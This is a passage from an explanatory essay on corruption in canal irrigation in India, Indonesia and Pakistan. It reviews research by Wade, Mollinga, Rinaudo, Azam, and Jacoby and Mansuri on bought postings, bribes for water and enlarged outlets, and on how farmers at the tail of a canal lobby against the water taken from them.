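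Much of this money went on buying votes, especially from low-caste and Scheduled Caste voters. Members of the politically dominant castes were more likely to vote with their faction. Politicians also had to keep spending between elections, because supporters expected favours. Wade adds that ministers might have to pay the Chief Minister, who heads the state government, for their portfolios. He suspected this was partly why the number of portfolios kept growing. Parties also charged for nominations, according to Suhardiman and Mollinga, and state parties had to contribute to national campaigns.

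The money therefore travelled in a circuit. Engineers passed some of what they took from farmers and the works budget to legislators and ministers, who spent it on gifts and favours in return for the votes that kept them in office and in control of the next round of transfers. Contractors also gave politicians money and electoral support. A minister could use a transfer to remove an engineer who was slow to pay or difficult about a favoured contractor's bill. Wade pointed out that these funds did pass through public life, in a sense, but were closed to scrutiny and unavailable for public programmes.

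Irrigation was an especially valuable department to control because it spent a great deal of money and its decisions affected the prosperity of villages and the prospects of the politicians who represented them. But Wade thought similar mechanisms operated in other departments, including apparently clean ones such as Agriculture and Labour Welfare. Suhardiman and Mollinga cite work by de Zwart (1992) that confirmed Wade's analysis in another region and sector.

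Wade's account is weakest where it links the sale of posts to the cost of elections. He had good reason to think that politicians took money from engineers and that they spent heavily on campaigns, but he could not trace how much of the engineers' money paid for campaigns. Some of that money certainly made politicians rich. If enrichment was the main motive, cheaper elections would do less good than he hoped.

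### Water as a political favour

Politicians could also use their control over engineers to direct the water. *On the waterfront* (Mollinga 1998) examines how this worked on the Tungabhadra Left Bank Canal and gives the canal's planned command area as 240,000 hectares.

Farmers at the head of the canal often grew rice illegally. The Karnataka Irrigation Act of 1965 made it an offence to grow a crop that the official plan did not allow, or to irrigate land outside the approved area or season. Every season, officials still compile long lists of the offending plots in each village and calculate the fines, but the lists have little effect on who gets water.

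Richer farmers lobbied to protect their water supply. The farmers at an outlet pooled money, often in proportion to their land, to pay for this and for guards. They chose a larger, well-connected farmer to represent them to the engineers. If the engineers did not provide enough water, the representative could turn to the local legislator. The legislator had reason to help because the richer farmers employed many of their poorer neighbours and lent them money, so they could often deliver their votes as a block. The engineer had reason to listen to the legislator, who had influence over the engineer's next posting.

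Richer farmers shared some of the extra water with their poorer neighbours to keep their support. A small farmer near the head of the canal might therefore do better under a powerful local patron than under the official plan, while a small farmer near the tail lost water as a result.

The richer farmers did not always win, because those on different stretches of the canal were competing with one another. Farmers downstream had legislators of their own, and they also blocked roads and held sit-ins. An engineer facing several rival groups had some freedom to choose between them. Farmers who shared a single outlet were much less evenly matched. Small farmers expected to lose disputes over water in the busiest weeks, so they planted crops that needed less water and earned less money. This prevented open quarrels, so the number of quarrels is a poor guide to how fairly farmers shared the water.

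Farmers who happened to own well-placed land also tended to become richer and buy more land, and people who were already rich tended to buy land where the water was good.

In the 1970s and 1980s, some tail-enders filed hundreds, and perhaps thousands, of petitions in the High Court of Karnataka, asking for the water that the official plan promised them. Mollinga looked up the cases in 1991 and 1992, interviewed lawyers who had worked on them, and found that tail-enders had lost confidence in legal action by the late 1980s. Their entitlements were clear and had a firm basis in law, so he attributes the failure to electoral politics and to the relations between officials and politicians.

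Mollinga's fieldwork in the region from 1991 onwards suggests that engineers later came to make less illicit income from selling water and relatively more from works, possibly because the department had fewer staff on the canals and less authority over them. The trade in posts seems to have continued much as before. Unequal water distribution has also persisted. It is a central subject of The Water Data Podcast's *The Deep Politics of Canal Irrigation in India with Peter Mollinga*, in which he draws on nearly 40 years of research on the canal.

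### Tests on India's senior civil servants

Wade thought this use of transfers was probably common in poor countries, but he had studied only a few places. Economists later tested parts of his account on the Indian Administrative Service, the small national corps that fills the top administrative posts in districts, state governments and state-owned companies. The Constitution prevents state politicians from dismissing or demoting the service's officers, but a Chief Minister can have them transferred.

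For *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani (2012) compiled the career histories of 2,800 officers between 1980 and 2004 and interviewed officers to find out which posts the service considered important. In an average year 53 percent of officers moved, and the average posting lasted 16 months, although official bodies had recommended three to five years. Officers were significantly more likely to be transferred when a state got a new Chief Minister, which happened in about one year in three.

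Frequent transfers do not prove that politicians use them for control. Iyer and Mani cite earlier research showing that two-thirds of the officers running districts in 1936, under British rule, had been in their posts for less than a year. In their data, about three-fifths of transfers were to posts of similar importance. The increase in transfers under new Chief Ministers is better evidence, because it links them to a change in who can order them.

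Iyer and Mani also built a model of how junior officers respond. An officer can work to become known as an expert or can cultivate loyalty to a party. In a simplified form of the model, the officer chooses expertise if

*U*<sub>H</sub> − *U*<sub>L</sub> ≥ *c*(*a*)

where *U*<sub>H</sub> is the value of an expert's career, *U*<sub>L</sub> is the value of a loyalist's, and *c*(*a*) is the cost of the effort needed to become an expert, which is lower for officers of greater initial ability *a*. If politicians give good posts to loyalists, *U*<sub>L</sub> rises, the left-hand side shrinks, and only the ablest officers still find expertise worth the trouble. The public loses twice, because less skilled people hold some important posts and because fewer junior officers bother to acquire skill.

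The data broadly fit this account. Officers who did better in the entrance examination spent more time in training and faced fewer political transfers, but over their careers they were no more likely than others to hold important posts. In Uttar Pradesh in the 1990s, officers were more likely to get important posts if they belonged to the caste that formed the Chief Minister's political base. Allocation was therefore partly parochial, in Scott's sense, because caste as well as money could help an officer get an important post.

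These findings support Wade's claim that politicians use transfers to control officials whom they cannot sack. They don't show whether anyone paid for a post, and they concern administrators, who had much stronger legal protection than canal engineers. They also don't show that transfers harmed the public, since road building and immunisation were no worse in districts where officers moved often. But that comparison may miss much of the damage Wade had in mind, because officers who stayed may have kept their posts by giving politicians what they wanted.

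*Bartering Bureaucrats* (Helms, Pandya and Sekhri, 2022) provides more direct evidence on whether politicians used postings to make money. In 2005 India removed the barriers to foreign investment in 110 industries, and most of the resulting growth in investment went to six states. Foreign companies need land, power and permits, which gave local officials new opportunities to take bribes. We would expect politicians to send their most capable officers to the districts that attracted investment if they mainly wanted growth, and loyal officers if they wanted a share of the companies' money.

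The researchers treated officers promoted from the state civil services as the loyal group. Chief Ministers nominate these officers, who have little chance of further promotion. Of them, 20 percent had first-class degrees, compared with 80 percent of those who entered through the national examination. Iyer and Mani had studied only the examination entrants.

Helms and colleagues compared districts before and after 2005 and found that officers moved more often where foreign investment arrived, with loyal officers accounting for the increase. The effect was stronger in more corrupt states. State legislators from these districts also became richer, but only if their party was in the governing coalition and their district had a high share of loyal officers. A general economic boom should have enriched opposition legislators too, so the pattern is fairly clear evidence of rents. The gains were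 in liquid assets, which are easier to acquire through corruption than land or buildings.

Helms and colleagues could not observe whether the legislators spent this money on elections. They cite separate research in which state politicians said their colleagues' campaign money came mainly from illicit funds. They also cite Brierley (2020), which found that officials in Ghana were more likely to engage in corruption on behalf of politicians who could transfer them to less desirable posts. Together, these results support most of the circuit Wade described, although much of the evidence comes from outside irrigation.

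### Posts and tribute in Indonesia

Suhardiman and Mollinga interviewed 100 people about the Indonesian payments called *upeti* between September 2003 and February 2005. Of these, 61 worked for the irrigation agency, 16 for other government bodies, and 23 were politicians, academics or members of civil society groups. Everyone acknowledged that the system existed, and all 61 agency officials said they had taken part by handing out or receiving money.

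The most desirable job was head of a construction project, often one funded by foreign donors. Officials gave their superiors money, luxury goods and services to get such a post, and the superiors chose candidates who would keep paying them. Other officials called project heads "ATMs". An Indian engineer in Wade's account bought a posting for a limited period, whereas an Indonesian project head kept paying a superior in return for protection.

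The money moved up through the agency's ranks, and officials of the same grade received equal shares. Some of it went into a collective fund that helped staff pay for medical care, travel and education. An official who refused to take part would therefore have let down colleagues as well as superiors.

Politics also affected appointments in Indonesia, where senior posts in the agency under Suharto went to people connected with Golkar, the ruling party. A later president abolished the public works ministry in 1999, but the agency's inner circle regained its power in 2001 after another change of president. In November 2003 the minister announced that officials no longer had to deliver *upeti*, but a mid-career official told the researchers that no minister could stop these payments as long as promotion depended on them.

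Suhardiman and Mollinga use this to argue against the usual economic diagnosis, in which a dishonest subordinate exploits a superior who cannot see what is going on. In the Indonesian agency, superior and subordinate knew the same facts and wanted the same thing. Suhardiman and Mollinga also doubt that higher salaries would end the payments, since officials do not take part only for personal gain. The first point is convincing, and it strengthens the case against relying on supervisors to catch individuals. The second is less certain, because the mid-career official's remark suggests that careers were still a strong incentive. Changing how the agency promoted people might have weakened the custom.

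The interviews support Wade's account of how officials obtained posts, how money moved upward and how parties protected the arrangement, but they do not address his argument about farmers. The Indonesian money came from construction, so the study gives no evidence that officials kept the water supply uncertain in order to sell water. The unanimous answers show that the practice was well known, but not how much money it involved.

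### Would it help to keep politicians out?

Ministers are still directly involved in posting irrigation engineers. The Pioneer's *Minor Irrigation Dept engineers get desired postings* describes a session in Uttar Pradesh at which the minister asked engineers one by one, by video link, where they wanted to work. He then told the department's top civil servant to move them to vacant posts under the rules. The newspaper called the process transparent. It could help honest staff, because engineers who can get a good post by asking in public have less reason to pay for one, but the minister still decided who went where.

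In Telangana, formed in 2014 from part of Andhra Pradesh, the government has used transfers to deal with misconduct. Fullhyderabad, a local news site, reports that the government moved a large group of irrigation engineers after complaints of favouritism in issuing official clearances. Earlier the same year, it had transferred the department's Engineer-in-Chief amid allegations of favouring a tainted subordinate. A transfer can break up a corrupt local arrangement quickly, but it keeps the engineers in government service and creates vacancies, so it does little good if the same people profit from filling them.

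One reform would be to guarantee officials a minimum time in each post. At the time of Iyer and Mani's study, a draft national law proposed two years for civil servants. In early consultations, eleven states agreed to this minimum for the officers who run districts, and ten refused outright. For those two years, the guarantee would protect an official who refused a politician's request. It would not stop the sale of posts, and it could raise their price. In the earlier example, a post that yields 100 a year is worth 150 if it lasts 18 months, but 200 if it is certain to last two years.

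Wade warned against the more radical idea of taking politicians out of irrigation altogether. He thought economists were too ready to accept the engineers' view that political interference was the problem. On many canals, a legislator was one of the few people outside the department who could make an engineer listen. If the government excluded legislators and changed nothing else, farmers might face worse extortion, because engineers would still control the gates and fewer people could restrain them.

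His warning is persuasive but incomplete. The legislator who helps a dry village may also be taking a share of what the engineer collects from it, and may be getting water for farmers near the head of the canal in another part of the constituency. But removing the legislator would end only the politicians' role in selling posts. Senior engineers already handled transfers of junior staff, and could go on selling those posts and keep more of the money.

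It would be safer to make the posts less profitable. The training and small reservoirs that Wade proposed might do this. The reservoirs would reduce the uncertainty about water that lets engineers collect bribes. In his later paper on trust, Wade also called for changes in how construction relates to canal operation and in where the operating budget comes from. If the engineers who ran the gates had no control over large construction contracts, their posts would be worth less to a dishonest buyer, and an honest engineer would have a better chance of getting one.

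Wade also wanted to reduce the cost of elections. Most Indian advocates of electoral reform argued that the country could not afford such expensive campaigns, but he thought they underrated the damage politicians did in raising the money. A candidate who spends less than the others will probably lose, so any limit has to bind all of them. Even then, a minister could still sell posts for private gain, so Wade also wanted political pressure from one or more mass parties strong enough to insist that officials meet standards of performance.

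## What did measuring the outlets of one Pakistani canal system show?

Wade learned about bribes mainly by talking to people on and around the canals. In the Chishtian area of Punjab, Pakistan, a researcher could measure what many of the bribes bought. Farmers there who want more water all season usually get their ungated outlet enlarged. The opening is under water for most of the year, but when the canal is dry, anyone can measure it and compare it with the official dimensions in the local engineer's books.

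Jean-Daniel Rinaudo, an agricultural economist, spent a total of three years in the area and described the trade in his doctoral thesis. *Encroached Entitlements* (Azam and Rinaudo, 2004) later used the measurements to test a mathematical model of the trade. The Chishtian canals carry water from the Sutlej river to about 75,000 hectares of cotton, wheat and other crops, in a region with less than 200 millimetres of rain a year. Fourteen distributaries supply 503 outlets, and about 23,000 farms depend on the system.

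### How farmers rented a larger outlet

Farmers could get extra water by siphoning it over the bank, paying a gatekeeper to send more down the distributary, or persuading senior engineers to authorise a second outlet, officially to wash salt out of the soil. According to *Rentes, corruption et lobbying politique* (Rinaudo, 2000), the most common method was to have the outlet enlarged during the annual closure in January.

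The farmers at an outlet sent a representative, often their largest landowner, to the engineer in charge of the area. The engineer met each group separately and kept the terms secret, so no group knew how much water the others had bought. The representative collected the bribe from the other farmers in proportion to their land. The deal lasted six months to a year. The department then restored the outlet to its proper size unless the farmers paid again. Farmers preferred short deals because the engineer might be transferred at any time, though a successor customarily waited until the end of the season or year before asking for new payments.

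In January 1996, staff of the International Irrigation Management Institute measured the outlets just after the canals had closed. Azam and Rinaudo counted an outlet as deliberately enlarged if at least one dimension exceeded the official figure by more than two centimetres. Local farmers and junior officials considered any smaller difference a normal building error. Of the 423 outlets with complete information, 95, or more than a fifth, had been enlarged. On the Shahar Farid distributary 38 percent of outlets were too large, while five smaller distributaries had none.

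An enlarged outlet is good evidence that farmers made a deal with an official, but the deal did not always involve a bribe. Rinaudo assumed that about half the groups paid nothing, because influential farmers could use political backing instead of money. A few groups further down the canals had paid for larger outlets just to get back water that others were taking upstream. The survey also missed siphons, cuts in the banks and gates left open, so it could not measure the whole illegal trade.

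The study also could not show how much extra water each group received. Of the 95 enlarged outlets, 62 had irregular shapes, because farmers and officials often haggled while the masons were at work, and the masons might knock out only a few bricks, or parts of bricks. There is no standard formula for the flow through such a hole, and the researchers had not measured the depth of water above it. They recorded only whether an outlet was enlarged, so an opening three centimetres too wide counted the same as one twice its proper size.

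### Nine winners and forty losers

Rinaudo used a computer simulation of Fordwah, the largest of the distributaries, to estimate how much water changed hands. Rinaudo, Strosser and Thoyer had published the work in *Distributing water or rents?* (2000). The simulation calculated the flow through each of about 80 outlets from the canal's inflow, the shape of its bed and the dimensions of the openings. It was accurate to within about 5 percent.

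An outlet's flow could differ from its authorised discharge even if nobody had tampered with it, so comparing the two would have been misleading. Near the head of Fordwah, erosion had widened the bed and lowered the water level, so 13 of the first 18 outlets got less than they were due. The water they missed flowed on to the middle stretch, where eight outlets that nobody had enlarged got too much. Rinaudo therefore ran the simulation twice, once with the canal as it was and once with nine badly enlarged outlets restored to their official size. Nothing else changed, so the difference between the two runs was due to the tampering.

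The nine outlets gained water worth an average of 55 dollars per hectare a year, and one gained 243 dollars. Forty outlets downstream lost an average of 7 dollars per hectare, and the worst affected lost 23. The average gain was about 13 percent of what a hectare of cotton followed by wheat earned after variable costs, while the average loss was less than 2 percent. Few farmers will campaign over 7 dollars a hectare, especially if they live in different villages and cannot tell who took the water.

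These values are rough. Rinaudo priced the water at what farmers paid for well water, which was reasonable on Fordwah because the groundwater there was good enough to replace canal water. Where groundwater is salty, losing the same amount of canal water could ruin a crop. He also assumed the distributary received its full authorised discharge, but in summer it received about 71 percent of that, so he may have overstated the volumes.

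The trade also seems to have favoured richer farmers. Rinaudo compared the four outlets that gained most with the four that lost most, and estimated that farm incomes averaged 41,850 rupees at the outlets that gained and 18,300 rupees at those that lost. Farmers at the favoured outlets cultivated about twice as much land. The comparison covers only eight outlets, and some of the difference in income may result from the extra water.

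### Why were the officials so cheap?

Rinaudo and his colleagues estimated from informal conversations with farmers and junior officials that a group of farmers paid 140 to 430 dollars a year for a larger outlet. The average was about 1.40 dollars per hectare, or 2.5 percent of what the farmers gained. That is much less than one might expect an official to charge when only he could approve the enlargement.

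Rinaudo suggests three explanations. First, farmers had to spend time and money organising and travelling to negotiate, and they paid before they knew how much water they would get, with no remedy if the official cheated them. Second, many small farmers lacked the money or contacts to bid. Third, officials needed to keep influential farmers happy because politicians there, as in India, controlled engineers' transfers.

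Even small bribes added up to a large income. If a quarter of the area's 520 or so outlets were enlarged and half of the groups using them paid the minimum of 140 dollars, the engineer in charge would collect about 9,100 dollars a year, five to eight times the official salary. Much of the bribe money went to superiors, who might send a junior engineer their telephone and electricity bills or ask for car repairs.

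Given how small the bribes were, it is puzzling that the tail-enders did not outbid the head-enders. At the highest rate, the nine groups on Fordwah would have paid less than 4,000 dollars in bribes in total. The 40 groups downstream were losing roughly 50,000 dollars a year, if their outlets each served about 190 hectares, the average for that canal. They could have offered the engineer several times as much to leave the nine outlets alone and still been better off, but Rinaudo found no case of tail-enders doing this.

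### A secret deal and an uncertain river

Azam and Rinaudo explain the puzzle with a model of two farmers on one distributary, a rich one upstream and a poor one downstream. Each stands for all the farmers at an outlet and has a right to water worth *q*, but the canal carries water worth 2*q* − *ε*, where *ε* is a random shortfall that averages zero. The upstream farmer takes extra water worth *δ* and pays the official a bribe, *β*. The downstream farmer then gets *q* − *δ* − *ε*.

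An honest inspector visits the canal with probability *p* and always detects an enlarged outlet. The official then suffers a penalty of *γδ*²/2, where *γ* measures the severity of punishment. The penalty rises faster than the amount of water taken, so a large theft is much riskier for the official than a small one.

The upstream farmer and the official first choose the amount of water that gives them the largest joint gain. They keep enlarging the outlet until another dollar's worth of water would add a dollar to the expected penalty, which happens when *pγδ* = 1. The amount they divert is therefore

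*δ* = 1/(*γp*)

They then divide the gain. If *η* is the farmer's bargaining power, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bribe is

*β* = (1 − *η*/2) × 1/(*γp*)

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *γ* is 0.05 and *η* is 0.8. The upstream farmer takes water worth 100 dollars and pays a bribe of 60. The penalty is 250 if an inspector comes, so the official expects to lose 50 and gain 10 overall from the deal. The farmer keeps 40, and the downstream farmer loses 100. Doubling the chance of inspection to 0.4 would halve the theft to 50 and the bribe to 30.

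The formula is a poor guide to the size of real bribes. It implies that the bribe is always at least half the value of the water, but the estimate from Chishtian was 2.5 percent. The discrepancy arises because Azam and Rinaudo, to keep the mathematics simple, chose a penalty that makes the expected punishment exactly half the value of the stolen water. Officials who accepted 2.5 percent must have expected to lose less than that from inspections. Rinaudo's interviews suggest they expected this because a superior who discovered corruption would usually take a share instead of punishing it. The model is more useful for explaining why theft responds to punishment and why farmers at the tail cannot pay to escape its effects.

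### Why the tail could not buy back its water

In the numerical example, the upstream farmer makes 40 dollars from a theft that costs the downstream farmer 100. The downstream farmer could offer an honest bargain, paying 40 dollars or slightly more for a promise to leave the outlet alone, and be nearly 60 dollars better off. But the upstream farmer could take the money and still make the usual deal with the official.

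| What happens | Upstream farmer gains | Downstream farmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream farmer pays, upstream farmer keeps the promise | 40 | 40 |
| Downstream farmer pays, upstream farmer steals anyway | 80 | 140 |
| Downstream farmer offers nothing | 40 | 100 |

The downstream farmer expects to be cheated, so offers nothing. Bribing the official would fail for the same reason. At the end of the year, the farmer knows roughly how much water was missing (*δ* + *ε*), but not how much of it someone stole. In a wet year, the farmer may not notice the theft at all. No court would enforce such a bargain anyway.

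Tail-enders could in theory have inspected the outlets themselves, but the upstream outlets were several kilometres away, in villages where these farmers were not welcome. Officials could keep the date of the repairs secret or send another crew to work at the tail at the same time. They could also restore an outlet to its proper size for show, then have a few bricks removed just before the water came back.

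Usually 20 to 50 farmers shared an outlet. They could watch one another much more easily, and Azam and Rinaudo report very little cheating within these groups. This fits their view that hidden information is the underlying cause of the problem, though close social ties would also discourage a farmer from stealing a neighbour's turn.

The officials had good reason to keep the tail-enders uninformed. Gauges at the heads of the distributaries had once shown how much water was entering, but most had been destroyed and not repaired. If a working gauge shows a normal flow and the tail is still dry, low water in the river is not the cause. Rinaudo says that officials removed gauges, or at least failed to replace unreadable ones, and were reluctant to let farmers see the registers of official outlet sizes. They also did little to smooth out fluctuations in the main canal, and sometimes made them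 worse, which helped to hide the effects of their deals. Some gauges may have broken through neglect, since the department was short of maintenance money, but an engineer who was selling water had no reason to spend that money on fixing them.

Azam and Rinaudo propose installing gauges at regular intervals along each distributary, marked with the normal water level. Farmers could then walk up from the tail and see where the level first fell below the mark, without measuring submerged outlets. This would be cheap, but the readings could mislead. The water near the head of Fordwah was low because of erosion, so farmers might have falsely accused their neighbours of theft. Someone would have to maintain the bed or adjust the marks as it changed.

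Better information would not be enough to make a water market work either. Upstream farmers would want a guarantee of payment at the end of the season, and many tail-enders could not be sure they would still have their land by then. Azam and Rinaudo also doubt that poor farmers would accept having to buy their own water from richer ones.

### Who had enlarged outlets?

The two farmers in the model cannot make a private bargain, so they compete for political help. The downstream farmer spends *x* on lobbying for an inspection, and the upstream farmer spends *y* on preventing one. In Chishtian, tail-enders mostly marched and demonstrated, while richer farmers used their contacts more discreetly.

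Azam and Rinaudo assume that the chance of inspection depends only on the ratio of *x* to *y*, and find that the ratio settles at 2/*η*. In the example it is 2.5, so the downstream farmer, who has 100 dollars at stake, spends two and a half times as much as the upstream farmer, who has 40 at stake. If politicians become more responsive to lobbying, both farmers spend more, but the extra spending is wasted because the ratio and the amount of stolen water stay the same.

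To test their ideas, Azam and Rinaudo ran a probit regression, which estimates how different characteristics affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether an outlet was enlarged. Rinaudo (2002), in *Corruption and allocation of water*, used data from 420 outlets to study the same question of which farmers took part. Some of the differences are visible in simple averages for the 423 outlets:

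| Characteristic of the outlet's farmers or land | Intact outlets | Enlarged outlets |
|---|---|---|
| One of nine powerful families owns land there | 47% | 68% |
| All the farmers are of local origin | 43% | 58% |
| A politician or top official owns land there | 25% | 22% |
| Average share of farmers cultivating over 8 hectares | 9.5% | 12.5% |

The nine families were large landlords with hundreds or thousands of hectares, and several claimed descent from Sufi saints or former kings. Their presence made an enlarged outlet more likely, even after the regression controlled for other differences. So did a higher share of farmers cultivating more than 8 hectares, roughly the size at which a tractor pays for itself. Groups made up entirely of families who had lived there before the British built the canals also enlarged their outlets more than mixed groups did. Interviews suggested these families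 felt they had a prior right to the water, and they may also have found it easier to act together.

Farmers were more likely to enlarge outlets that had a small official ration, and somewhat more likely to enlarge those near the head of a distributary. They were less likely to enlarge outlets where groundwater had risen to the surface, since more water would have harmed the crops. They were also less likely to enlarge outlets that served more landowners with over 10 hectares. Azam and Rinaudo think this is because such owners often rented out their land for a fixed sum, and because each left it to the others to negotiate for more water.

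The regression classified 78.5 percent of the outlets correctly, only slightly better than the 77.5 percent that guessing "intact" every time would have achieved. The results are more useful for showing which groups were more likely to have enlarged outlets than for predicting which individual outlets were enlarged.

Azam and Rinaudo found no statistically significant evidence that an outlet was more likely to be enlarged if a member of parliament or a top civil servant owned land there. They attach particular importance to this result, which they had expected because in their model the lobbying of upstream and downstream farmers cancels out. They admit that land owned by an office-holder may be a poor measure of political influence.

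There are stronger reasons to doubt that the result supports the model. All nine landlord families had members in politics, and their land did make an enlarged outlet more likely, so the estimate for landlord families may include some of the effect of political influence. The estimate for office-holders is also too imprecise to rule out a positive effect more than half as large as the one for landlord families. And by Rinaudo's own account, political backing helps farmers bargain with officials, which in the model means a higher *η* and therefore more stolen water.

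The survey covers one area at one time, and a few old families had unusual power there, so the winners may be different elsewhere in Punjab. Jacoby and Mansuri, in *Governing the Commons?*, later studied nearly a quarter of a million irrigators in the Indus basin. They found that the water supply fell more steeply from head to tail where farmers at the head had more political influence than those at the tail.

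## When can complaints from the tail restrain a corrupt official?

Farmers at the tail who cannot inspect the upstream outlets or buy back their water can still complain to the official's superiors. Complaints may restrain even an official whom no inspector would catch, because losing a lucrative post also means losing the bribes that come with it. Jacoby and Mansuri built a model of this threat and tested it on channels across Punjab.

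### A contest over the official's post

In the model, the outlets along one channel serve equal areas of land and have equal legal shares of water. Each extra unit of water is worth less than the one before, and farmers take water until another unit would be worth nothing to them. Those at the head draw first and leave none for those at the tail. The local official finds it too much trouble to stop them and instead charges a bribe at each head outlet.

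Suppose a canal has ten outlets, each entitled to one unit of water worth 1.5. A second unit would add 0.5, and a third would add nothing. If the first five outlets take two units each, the last five get none. Each head outlet gains 0.5 and each tail outlet loses 1.5, so the total value of the water falls from 15 to 10.

The two groups then lobby the official's superiors, going "over the head" of the official, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn put it in a summary of the research. Head-enders want the official to stay. Tail-enders want the superiors to transfer the official and enforce the legal shares themselves, at least for a time. If *e*<sub>H</sub> and *e*<sub>T</sub> are the efforts that head and tail put into lobbying, the chance that the head wins and the theft continues is

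*P* = *ι*<sub>H</sub>*e*<sub>H</sub> / (*ι*<sub>H</sub>*e*<sub>H</sub> + *ι*<sub>T</sub>*e*<sub>T</sub>)

Here *ι* (the Greek letter iota) stands for a group's influence, meaning how much each unit of its effort counts with the superiors.

Each group lobbies in proportion to what it could lose. The five tail outlets stand to lose all their water, worth 7.5. The five head outlets stand to lose only what they keep after paying the bribe *b*, which is 5 × (0.5 − *b*). Let *θ* be the head's influence divided by the tail's, and Ω the tail's stake divided by the head's. The chance that the theft survives is then

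*P* = *θ* / (*θ* + Ω)

The more the official takes from head-enders, the less reason they have to defend the official, and this limits the bribe. If head-enders and tail-enders had equal influence, a bribe of 0.10 per outlet would give the official a 21 percent chance of keeping the post and an expected income of 0.11. A bribe of 0.40 would cut the chance to 6 percent, for an expected income of 0.13. If the official demanded the full 0.50, nobody at the head would lobby.

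The bribe that earns the official most is

*b*\* = *r* + Δ*s* − √(*r*(*r* + Δ*s*))

where Δ*s* is a head outlet's gain from theft before paying the bribe, and *r* is the tail's stake divided by the number of head outlets and by *θ*. With equal influence, *r* is 7.5 / 5 = 1.5, so *b*\* is 2 − √3, or about 0.27. Greater influence at the head changes the outcome as follows:

| Head's influence relative to the tail's | Bribe per head outlet | Chance that theft survives | Official's expected income |
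|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.27 | 13% | 0.18 |
| Four times as great | 0.30 | 35% | 0.52 |
| Nine times as great | 0.33 | 50% | 0.83 |

A more influential head coalition can give up more of its gain and still protect the official, so the official charges a higher bribe. The higher bribe weakens the head's lobbying slightly. If the bribe had stayed at 0.27, a fourfold advantage in influence would have raised the chance of survival to 38 percent instead of 35. Jacoby and Mansuri prove that the weaker lobbying never outweighs the direct advantage of greater influence, so theft always becomes more likely as *θ* rises.

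### Where the model is too kind to the tail

In the example, theft has an even chance of surviving only if the head is nine times as influential as the tail. That seems optimistic, given how long theft has persisted on real canals. The tail-enders in the model know exactly what they have lost and who took it, whereas in Chishtian the secrecy of the deals was a large part of the problem. The model's tail-enders also act together, while real ones live in different villages and would each prefer to leave the protesting to others. The model can allow for this only by giving the tail a lower *ι*.

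The superiors in the model also take no share of the bribes. When superiors do take a share, as many did in South India and Chishtian, removing the official costs them money. And if a minister sells the vacant post, farmers at the tail may be no better off.

Lobbying is expensive even for tail farmers who usually win. With equal influence, farmers at the tail outlets in the example lose an average of 1.0 to theft and spend another 0.87 on lobbying to prevent it.

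The model may understate what complaints can do, because it assumes that the amount of water stolen is fixed and that lobbying affects only whether the theft continues. Rinaudo and his colleagues thought officials in Chishtian also adjusted the deals they allowed, to keep opposition from the tail below the level that would endanger their posts.

The formula also implies that the bribe is always more than half of the head-enders' gain. The Chishtian estimate was 2.5 percent, so this model, like Azam and Rinaudo's, predicts bribes that are much too large. Jacoby and Mansuri had no data on bribes and tested only what the model implies about water and land prices.

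### Water and land prices on 448 channels

In 2016 the World Bank commissioned a survey of irrigators at the head and tail of channels across Punjab. The Irrigation Department's *patwaris*, junior record-keepers who list farmers and their land to calculate water fees, reported who owned how much land, which families had held influential positions, and what the land was worth. The survey firm visited one outlet at each end of every channel to check their reports. Jacoby and Mansuri's final sample included about 220,000 irrigators at 3,923 outlets on 448 channels.

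The study measured water delivery using the department's daily records of flow at the head and tail of each channel. It calculated the delivery performance ratio, which is actual flow divided by authorised flow, at both ends for the summer season (mid-April to mid-October).

Between 2006 and 2014, the ratio averaged 0.053 lower at the tail than at the head, a gap equal to about 8 percent of what the tail received. On about 7 percent of channels, the tail's ratio was less than half the head's. The average gap was slightly smaller on the other channels the department still managed, and it seems to have narrowed over the period.

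These figures imply that, on average, the tail received about 65% of its authorised flow and the head about 70%. Most of the tail's shortfall therefore already existed where the water entered the channel. Low rivers, or decisions or theft higher up the system, could explain that part. On an average channel, tail-enders would have been wrong to blame the whole shortage on farmers upstream on the same channel.

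Land at a head outlet was worth about 11 percent more per acre than land at a tail outlet, although the two were typically little more than 10 kilometres apart. Within the area served by a single outlet, land at the start of the field channel was worth 15 percent more than land at the end. Seepage would cause some of the difference even if nobody cheated.

### Why are the average shortages so small?

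An 8 percent gap is hard to reconcile with reports of tail-enders whose fields have gone barren. Specialists disagree about how common such cases are. In Dialogue Earth's *Irrigation in Pakistan*, Arif Anwar, who headed the International Water Management Institute in Pakistan, said he found little "factual evidence" for the tail-enders' claims. He suggested that crops near the head look better because the groundwater there is usually better. Khalid Mohtadullah, a water policy expert, told the same outlet that he had observed "serious inequity", with farmers at the head and in the middle taking more than their share.

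The position of the gauges explains some of the difference. The gauge at the head measures what enters the channel, not what the first outlets take from it. Suppose a channel receives its full authorised flow, but the upper half of the outlets take 20 percent too much and the lower half go 20 percent short. The farmers' ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, but the gauges show 1.0 and 0.8, which is half the true gap.

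The readings also come from the department whose staff are under suspicion. An official who sells water has reason to overstate the flow at the tail. If officials do this most on channels with powerful farmers at the head, the figures will understate the effect of those farmers' influence.

Jacoby and Mansuri also included only channels with 9 to 52 outlets and no smaller channels branching off them. Fordwah, in Chishtian, has about 80 outlets and would have been too large. The survey left out outlets that had closed permanently, some for lack of water, but only two channels were excluded because all their tail outlets had closed.

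Other studies suggest that the result depends on the part of the system measured. Anwar and Ul Haq (2013), in *An old-new measure of canal water inequity*, compared the depth of water delivered over a crop season and found that distribution was relatively equitable at the distributary level. On the Hakra canal, Awan and Anwar found that farmers in the head, middle and tail reaches used 40, 34 and 26 percent of the canal water. Those shares cover a whole canal command, so they probably include differences between distributaries, which comparing the two ends of one channel leaves out.

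The average probably describes a typical medium-sized channel in Punjab reasonably well, though it may understate the shortage somewhat. It is a poor guide to the worst channels, where the tail may be nearly dry. Thousands of farmers can have good reason to protest even when the average shortage in their province is small.

### How much did influence matter?

Jacoby and Mansuri measured influence mainly by land. They combined the holdings of brothers, who usually cooperate over inherited land, and compared the largest family holdings at the two ends of each channel. On average, neither end had much of an advantage. Only 2 percent of families owned more than about 46 acres at the head, or 48 at the tail.

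They then estimated how the gap in water varied with relative influence, using flows from 2011 to 2014. Leaving out the control variables, the equation was

log(*D*<sub>H</sub> / *D*<sub>T</sub>) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β* log *θ*

where *D*<sub>H</sub> and *D*<sub>T</sub> are the delivery performance ratios at head and tail. Because the equation compares two ends of the same channel, anything that affects both equally, such as a low river, drops out. The estimate of *β* was about 0.19, which means that doubling the head's relative influence raised its ratio by about 14 percent relative to the tail's.

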